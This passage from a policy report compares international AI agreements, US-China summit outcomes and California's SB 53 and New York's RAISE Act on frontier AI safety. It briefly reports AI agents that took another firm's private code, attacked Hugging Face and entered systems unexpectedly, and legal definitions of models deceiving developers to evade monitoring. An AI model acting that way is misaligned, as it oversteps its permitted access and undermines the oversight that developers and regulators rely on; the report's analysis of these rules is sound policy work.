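| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | No published text | Warnings about incidents |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | No | Internal controls and audits |

### Declarations, company promises and one convention

The Bletchley Declaration, from a November 2023 summit in Britain, matters mostly because the United States and China both signed it. They accepted that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised research and more summits but set no limits on the models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

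At the Seoul summit, companies went further than governments had. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, the last promise is a conditional ban on dangerous models. China's Zhipu AI signed the commitments alongside most of the leading American developers. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and faces no penalty for moving them, as most of the leading companies have done.

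The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty in the table. Its parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention therefore covers some catastrophic risks, since a model that helped to kill thousands of people would threaten human rights. But its exemptions are wide. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence. Governments can also either apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

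Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue over whether the exemption covers OpenAI's July test. The company never meant to release the main model involved, but its agents took private code from another firm.

The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The United States signed it in 2024 under President Biden, but does not have to apply it unless it ratifies it. China took no part in the negotiations. European ratifications alone would therefore not bind the two countries that matter most.

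The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. An agreed account of the risks would still be useful. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, lists disagreement over basic facts among the obstacles to cooperation. It also notes that the UN generally cannot override sovereign states' wishes on technology.

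The United States, China and all other G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles in North Carolina in early September 2026. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector through existing authorities, avoid creating new AI regulators, and reserve new rules for truly new situations. An international inspectorate like the one in MIRI's draft would go against that advice.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China, meanwhile, launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". To these countries, a treaty that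 restricted chips without offering access to AI would look like American export controls backed by more governments.

### The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. In May, the two sides planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

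Officials held the first separate talks on AI just before the Washington summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges that were "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is diplomatic language for a meeting without a result. The summit itself did produce one. The official American account is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes its two commitments on AI:

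- A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the countries exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026".
- A communication channel between the two governments for SI incidents.

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean it focuses on machines more capable than people. China's statement also included the channel and a November dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

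Trump ruled out going further. On the day he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Two days later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up the technology to China.

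By the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Trump's tone had changed. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he promised "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or how they would be applied, and gave no timetable. On the evidence so far, the two leaders intend to set guardrails but have not agreed on any rules.

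The Chinese account is even less detailed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout does not mention guardrails.

Bessent said the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would extend the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Xinhua's readout contains no limit on military AI, so China may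 not think it accepted one.

The United States and China have held the dialogue at least once, in September. In a speech earlier in November, Bessent was still describing what he expected the two sides to exchange, including methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Korea Times took the November date to refer to the Shenzhen summit. The promised exchange may therefore have been the leaders' conversation, in which case the technical work has hardly started. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

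### The White House accord with six companies

The White House has obtained more detailed promises from American companies than from China. In late September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI. It requires each company to set up "four layers" of control and audit, according to the Israeli news site ynet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

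In early December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Some of these controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as agents from four companies did in 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

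The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. TNOnline's *EUA* reported that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop auditing standards.

The accord could help a future treaty by creating a group of auditors who know how these companies work. But it doesn't limit what the companies may train, and they can miss a deadline without breaking any law. No Chinese developer signed it, so China could not count the accord as American restraint.

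### What Washington and Beijing want

The American position rests on the country's lead in AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Wilkinson and colleagues see little reason for the United States to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate that industry itself. This is a fair description of American incentives for accidents that start in American companies, but it is weaker for dangers that start in China, which the United States cannot regulate.

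If Trump's estimate of the US lead over China is right, the United States could slow down for some months and stay ahead, but he treats the lead as a reason to keep going.

China's stated position sounds more favourable to a treaty, and Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. But a freeze at present levels would keep China in second place. Wilkinson and colleagues also think that China cannot accept outside access to its confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That objection applies mainly to audits of models and training runs. Counting chips or limiting the connections between them would require less access, although China would still have to reveal where its data centres are.

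Beijing also wants advanced chips, which Washington is increasingly unwilling to provide. A US rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent restricted chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seems to want joint management of risks while keeping its technological advantage. A Chinese negotiator would ask why China should help manage the risks if doing so means accepting that advantage.

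The United States could in principle offer to sell more chips to monitored Chinese data centres in return for an agreement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the US Commerce Department had by May approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If they performed like H100s, they could together complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just over three days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its shipments of H200 chips to China.

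Congress may soon prevent a president from making that exchange without its approval. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China.

### The Senate, executive agreements and public opinion

Under the two-thirds rule, a treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027. Even if all of them voted for an AI treaty, it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans. In 2010, 13 Republicans helped approve the New START treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26. In 1999, however, most Republicans opposed the comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and the Senate rejected it.

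A treaty's chances in the Senate depend partly on the party of the president who negotiates it. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5. Republicans would more readily support an agreement with China signed by Trump than one signed by a Democrat, and many Democrats already want stricter rules on AI. The Senate vote is therefore a smaller obstacle than Trump's own reluctance.

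A president can also avoid the two-thirds rule with an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law as a treaty does. One kind needs ordinary legislation passed by both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon used this kind for his 1972 agreement to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. Ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, so an AI agreement with full Democratic support would need four Republicans instead of 11. Democrats will also have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, well above a majority.

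The other form relies on the president's own powers and needs no vote in Congress. That would probably be enough for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, because neither requires a company to do anything new. A cap on training compute, however, would need a statute to bind companies. If the cap counted as arms control and was militarily significant, federal law would also require a treaty or an act of Congress.

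A president can easily leave an international agreement that Congress has not approved. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016, Trump took the United States out, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. China would have reason to doubt any AI agreement that the next US president could cancel, particularly one that required China to open its data centres.

The November elections brought more members to Congress who want to act on AI, although not necessarily in cooperation with China. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They also describe a new cross-party AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members who want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

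The exit poll shows that voters care about AI, but it doesn't show which limits they want or whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Some of the anger in the elections was about noise and pollution near data centres, which a treaty on catastrophic risk would not fix. Trump is also less able to keep a promise to Xi now that his party has lost both houses of Congress, as an analyst said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

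### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments will coordinate quickly only when a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore, and that better summits and clearer principles will not end the deadlock. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. Their examples are the Chernobyl accident, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* had already suggested that the choice might be either to change the incentives of companies and states or to wait for a crisis.

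Chernobyl fits the argument only partly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted one convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. Agreeing on rules to prevent accidents took longer. Governments adopted a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations only in 1994, and it left each country in charge of its own reactors.

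Covid-19 is a worse precedent. It killed millions of people, yet member states of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. Wilkinson and colleagues call the response to the pandemic disjointed and accept that crises do not reliably lead to good governance. An AI crisis could similarly divide governments if they suspected each other of causing it. Some of the feared AI disasters would also leave no one able to learn from them.

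They advise governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed red lines, to give their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency, and to build the technical means to shut models down. Chatham House suggests leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments are ready to bring a treaty into force. That would make drafting easier, but negotiators would then face those questions during an emergency, when they had the least time. The verification methods that MIRI's team and others want would take years to develop, so researchers would have to start well before any crisis.

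The events of 2026 are a small test of the theory. Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. About two months after the attack, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. By November, Trump was talking about guardrails while the United States dealt with a growing number of technology outages. The timing fits the paper's argument, although the two governments had already discussed guardrails in May. So far, alarming incidents have led to a promise to communicate, much as Chernobyl did at first.

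### Whether a narrow agreement could come first

In September, Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global system of alerts. The first step should be easy, since the United States and China have both belonged to the treaty banning biological weapons since the 1980s or earlier. Both governments also have an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists.

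Cold War history partly supports starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. Agreements on preventing accidents at sea and limiting missiles followed in 1972. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments shortly before the hotline agreement, so this history also supports the crisis argument. The two governments also had roughly comparable fears, whereas Trump believes the United States is winning.

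Relations between Washington and Beijing give less reason for optimism. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed to restore it in 2023. A hotline that closes during a political dispute may be unavailable when an AI incident occurs. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks. Chinese intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. The agreement was also narrow and did not lead to a wider one.

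Talks can also replace action. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says that the summits served China's aim of "dragging things out". An American president could also use the summits to delay, by citing them whenever someone called for limits on AI at home. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor even their understanding on military AI.

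An agreement on warnings and testing methods looks achievable within a year or two, because it requires little of either government and doesn't need a Senate vote. A binding cap on training looks unlikely in that time unless Trump changes his mind about slowing AI development, perhaps after an accident. The narrower agreement would still be worth having. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, a prompt call could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government.

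That call can happen only if Washington knows about the break-in. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the full intrusion by its agents in July, and no diplomatic channel could have carried a warning before then. The two governments would need to define a reportable incident and set a deadline for companies to report it. California and New York laws already contain such a definition and deadline.

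## What the California and New York laws require

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The two laws share most of their wording. Both require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and both let the state fine the largest developers for breaking their own published rules. Neither requires developers to seek approval before training or releasing a model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

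### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) passed both houses of the California Legislature in August 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training, the model itself and every modified copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether a sudden one could disrupt critical infrastructure.

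The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have prohibited the developer from using such a model internally for anything beyond training and testing. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report and give the attorney general the full report on request.

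Companies that rent out computing power would also have had duties if they operated a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s, or fewer if the state counted less precise arithmetic. They would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to shut down the customer's work. If the threshold was 100,000 H100s, a customer could have rented a cluster of 25,000 and finished a run of 10^26 operations in about four months without triggering any of these checks.

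Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. But he rejected leaving the subject to the federal government, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

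His point about small models is fair, but it is an argument for a broader law. The law he signed a year later changed developers' duties much more than it changed which developers were covered. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved most of its duties for companies with high revenue.

### The California Report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their technology, since they know it best, and others can check what they disclose.

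The first argument for disclosure was how little the public knew. In a 2024 index of major developers' openness, the average score was 31% for information on how they reduced risks and 15% for information on their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues thought that disclosure would cost companies little, since they already produce much of the information for their own use. To argue that the information should also be checked, they cited tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which had recorded the risks of climate change in internal documents. The report did not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but it concluded that a company with a commercial interest in the answer should not be the only one assessing the danger.

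It favoured three checks: third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It noted that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. An employee who reveals that a company has ignored its own safety policy may therefore have no protection, because ignoring the policy may be legal. It advised starting with a narrow list of reportable incidents, because other industries' systems had sometimes collected so many minor reports that serious ones were hard to find.

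Wiener built these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, the month after the final report appeared, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The statute's findings cite the working group. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms. He presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

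SB 53 follows the "trust" half of the advice more closely than the "verify" half. It requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits. It also lacks the legal safe harbour that the report favoured for independent researchers. Companies' terms of service can expose these researchers to bans or lawsuits for testing a model's safety.

### Who SB 53 covers, and which risks

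The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its parent company and other affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

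The count of operations includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A company that trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then applies 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold. A company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model probably has not, because the definition of a developer depends on the computing power the company itself used or intends to use. The definition does not mention the computation used to generate training data, so a small model distilled from a frontier model would normally fall outside the law.

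Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, because small companies like China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The Legislature added the revenue test anyway, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged in its findings that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

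Under the law's definition, a catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can find in similar form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model helped a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the thefts would total $2 billion, but none would come close to the $1 billion threshold. Legislators were evidently thinking more of sudden disasters than of harm that builds up across many users.

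### Safety frameworks and reports

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- draws on national and international standards and on industry practice;
- sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- reduces the risks it finds;
- reviews those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
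- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- decides when to update the framework;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure its own staff follow these procedures;
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company chooses its own thresholds, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but ignoring them now breaks the law. The company can still loosen them, but it must then publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so the change may take effect before anyone outside knows about it. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

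A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer's report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. The system cards that leading companies already publish can satisfy this duty.

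A company can publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders have no time to object before the release. A company that does not release a model never has to publish a report on it, and letting an outside evaluator test the model does not count as release.

The law relies on confidential reporting for internal models. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can propose another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need them. They would give officials some information about models the public has never heard of, but no more than the developer's own assessments contain.

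Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full version on request, but SB 53 has no such clause. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers may not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks. A reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

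### Incident reports

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

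Only the last of these gives officials a warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The narrow list fits the California Report's advice to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, but it leaves out events a government would surely want to know about.

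Every frontier developer, large or not, must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the time runs from discovery, a company that is slow to notice an incident can still report it on time. Members of the public can also report incidents.

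Like the internal-use summaries, these reports are not part of the public record. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and updates

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The developer need not have broken any law, which closes the gap Bommasani and colleagues had identified. The protection also covers reports that a developer has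 violated SB 53.

If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least quarterly, it must share the reports with its directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report being shared.

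Other staff can rely only on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something alarming but legal therefore has less protection than the bill would have given. The special protection does not cover telling a journalist.

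Only the attorney general can sue for penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. These penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers.

Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can't make the changes itself, so SB 53's compute threshold stays at 10^26 until legislators act. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the threshold every year by regulation, which is faster than passing a new law.

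### How New York differs

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced nearly all of its text with wording based on SB 53. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Some published guides describe the law incorrectly, including JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which gives July 2027 as the effective date and describes an audit duty that the final text does not contain.

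New York uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. Its requirements for the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries are also nearly the same, although New York requires the framework to describe the company's procedures "in detail". To send internal-use summaries less often than quarterly, a developer in New York needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give written notice of a reasonable schedule.

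New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second test, a company can't delay the report simply by continuing to investigate. SB 1047 used almost the same formula. For imminent danger to life, both states require a report within 24 hours.

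A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, will administer the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list anyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did within the past five years. Large developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

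This resembles a licence, but the law gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of costs. The public list of registered developers may be more useful than the penalty, because it will show which companies accept that the law applies to them.

New York's office can also write rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It could therefore ask for a follow-up report after an incident, for example, without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. Each year from 2028, the New York office must report on incidents and recommend any changes to the law. It may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which is broader than California's list of recipients.

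In New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but that cap applies only to the first. As in California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and smaller frontier developers do not face them.

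RAISE applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A chatbot available to New Yorkers would almost certainly qualify. A research model that a company trained and used entirely in California and Texas would not. SB 53 has no such clause, so it could still apply to that model. New York also exempts academic research at its own accredited universities and Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

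New York's law has no whistleblower clause, but the state's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not they work on a safety team. Employees do not have a right to an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, with monthly updates on what the company has done about their report.

### What New York dropped

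The version that passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares that version with SB 53, which explains why some of its figures no longer match New York law. The main changes were:

| | June 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
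| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Detailed test records | Kept until five years after deployment ends | No such duty |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if they cost more than $5 million in computing | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
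| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important provision dropped from the RAISE Act was the release ban. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes a duty not to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that duty, the attorney general could have argued in court that a company should have withheld a model. Under the final law, the state would have to show that the company violated its own framework or one of its duties to report and tell the truth. Developers could reasonably complain that nobody knew what "unreasonable" meant for such a new technology, but a company that writes a vague framework now runs little risk of being found in breach of it.

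The test records would have helped outsiders check a company's results. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, they had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The June version also had a longer list of reportable incidents, including the theft or escape of model weights and a critical failure of the developer's controls. These incidents had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured.

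Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included third-party audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers had removed the whistleblower section by June 2025, before the final negotiations. Illinois has since enacted the audit requirement that New York dropped.

The negotiations strengthened the law in some places. The final version halves the number of casualties in the definition of harm, and adds the new office, the disclosure statements and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

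### One model under both laws

Suppose a privately held company had revenue of $600 million in 2026. On 1 February 2027 it starts to train its first frontier model, using 3×10^26 operations, and it releases the model on 1 July. Its staff work on the model in both states, and customers in both states use it. The company owes the following:

| When | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027, when training starts | A published safety framework; notice of their rights to safety staff; an anonymous reporting channel | A published safety framework; a disclosure statement; a share of the office's costs |
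| Every three months | A summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | The same, to New York's office |
| By 1 July 2027, at release | A transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | The same report |
| After a critical safety incident | A report within 15 days | A report within 72 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | Disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
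| If the framework changes materially | The new text and reasons within 30 days | The same |
| By February 2028, then yearly | A review of the framework | The same |
| By February 2029 | No renewal | A renewed disclosure statement |

One framework and one transparency report could satisfy both states, provided the framework is detailed enough for New York. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more. If staff establish at noon on 1 September that the model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the company must report to New York by noon on 4 September and to California by 16 September. The company would probably prepare one report and send it to both states by the earlier deadline.

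If it reported to neither, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. The two fines together would be at most a third of one per cent of its revenue. The training run would cost about $417 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per H100 per hour. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of that cost, or about $42 million, for a first violation that harmed someone or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

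Now suppose that the company's revenue in 2026 was $400 million and everything else is the same. It is still a frontier developer, but no longer a large one. These duties fall away:

- the safety framework, with its reviews and the duty to comply with it;
- the summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report;
- the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use;
- California's anonymous reporting channel;
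- New York's disclosure statement and share of costs.

The company must still publish the seven basic facts when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California it must also tell its safety staff about their rights and must not retaliate against them. But neither law provides a civil penalty if the company fails to publish the facts, conceals an incident or lies about a risk. A whistleblower could still sue over retaliation, and California's attorney general might try to use the state's general law on unfair business practices.

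A company that can spend $417 million on one training run is not the kind of small business that legislators wanted to spare. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE would both have covered it fully, because their tests were based on a developer's spending on computing. A revenue test also takes effect late for a fast-growing company. If this one earned $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer only on 1 January 2028, six months after releasing the model. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would never become a large developer, however capable its models were.

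## How the state laws work in practice, and the moves to make them stricter

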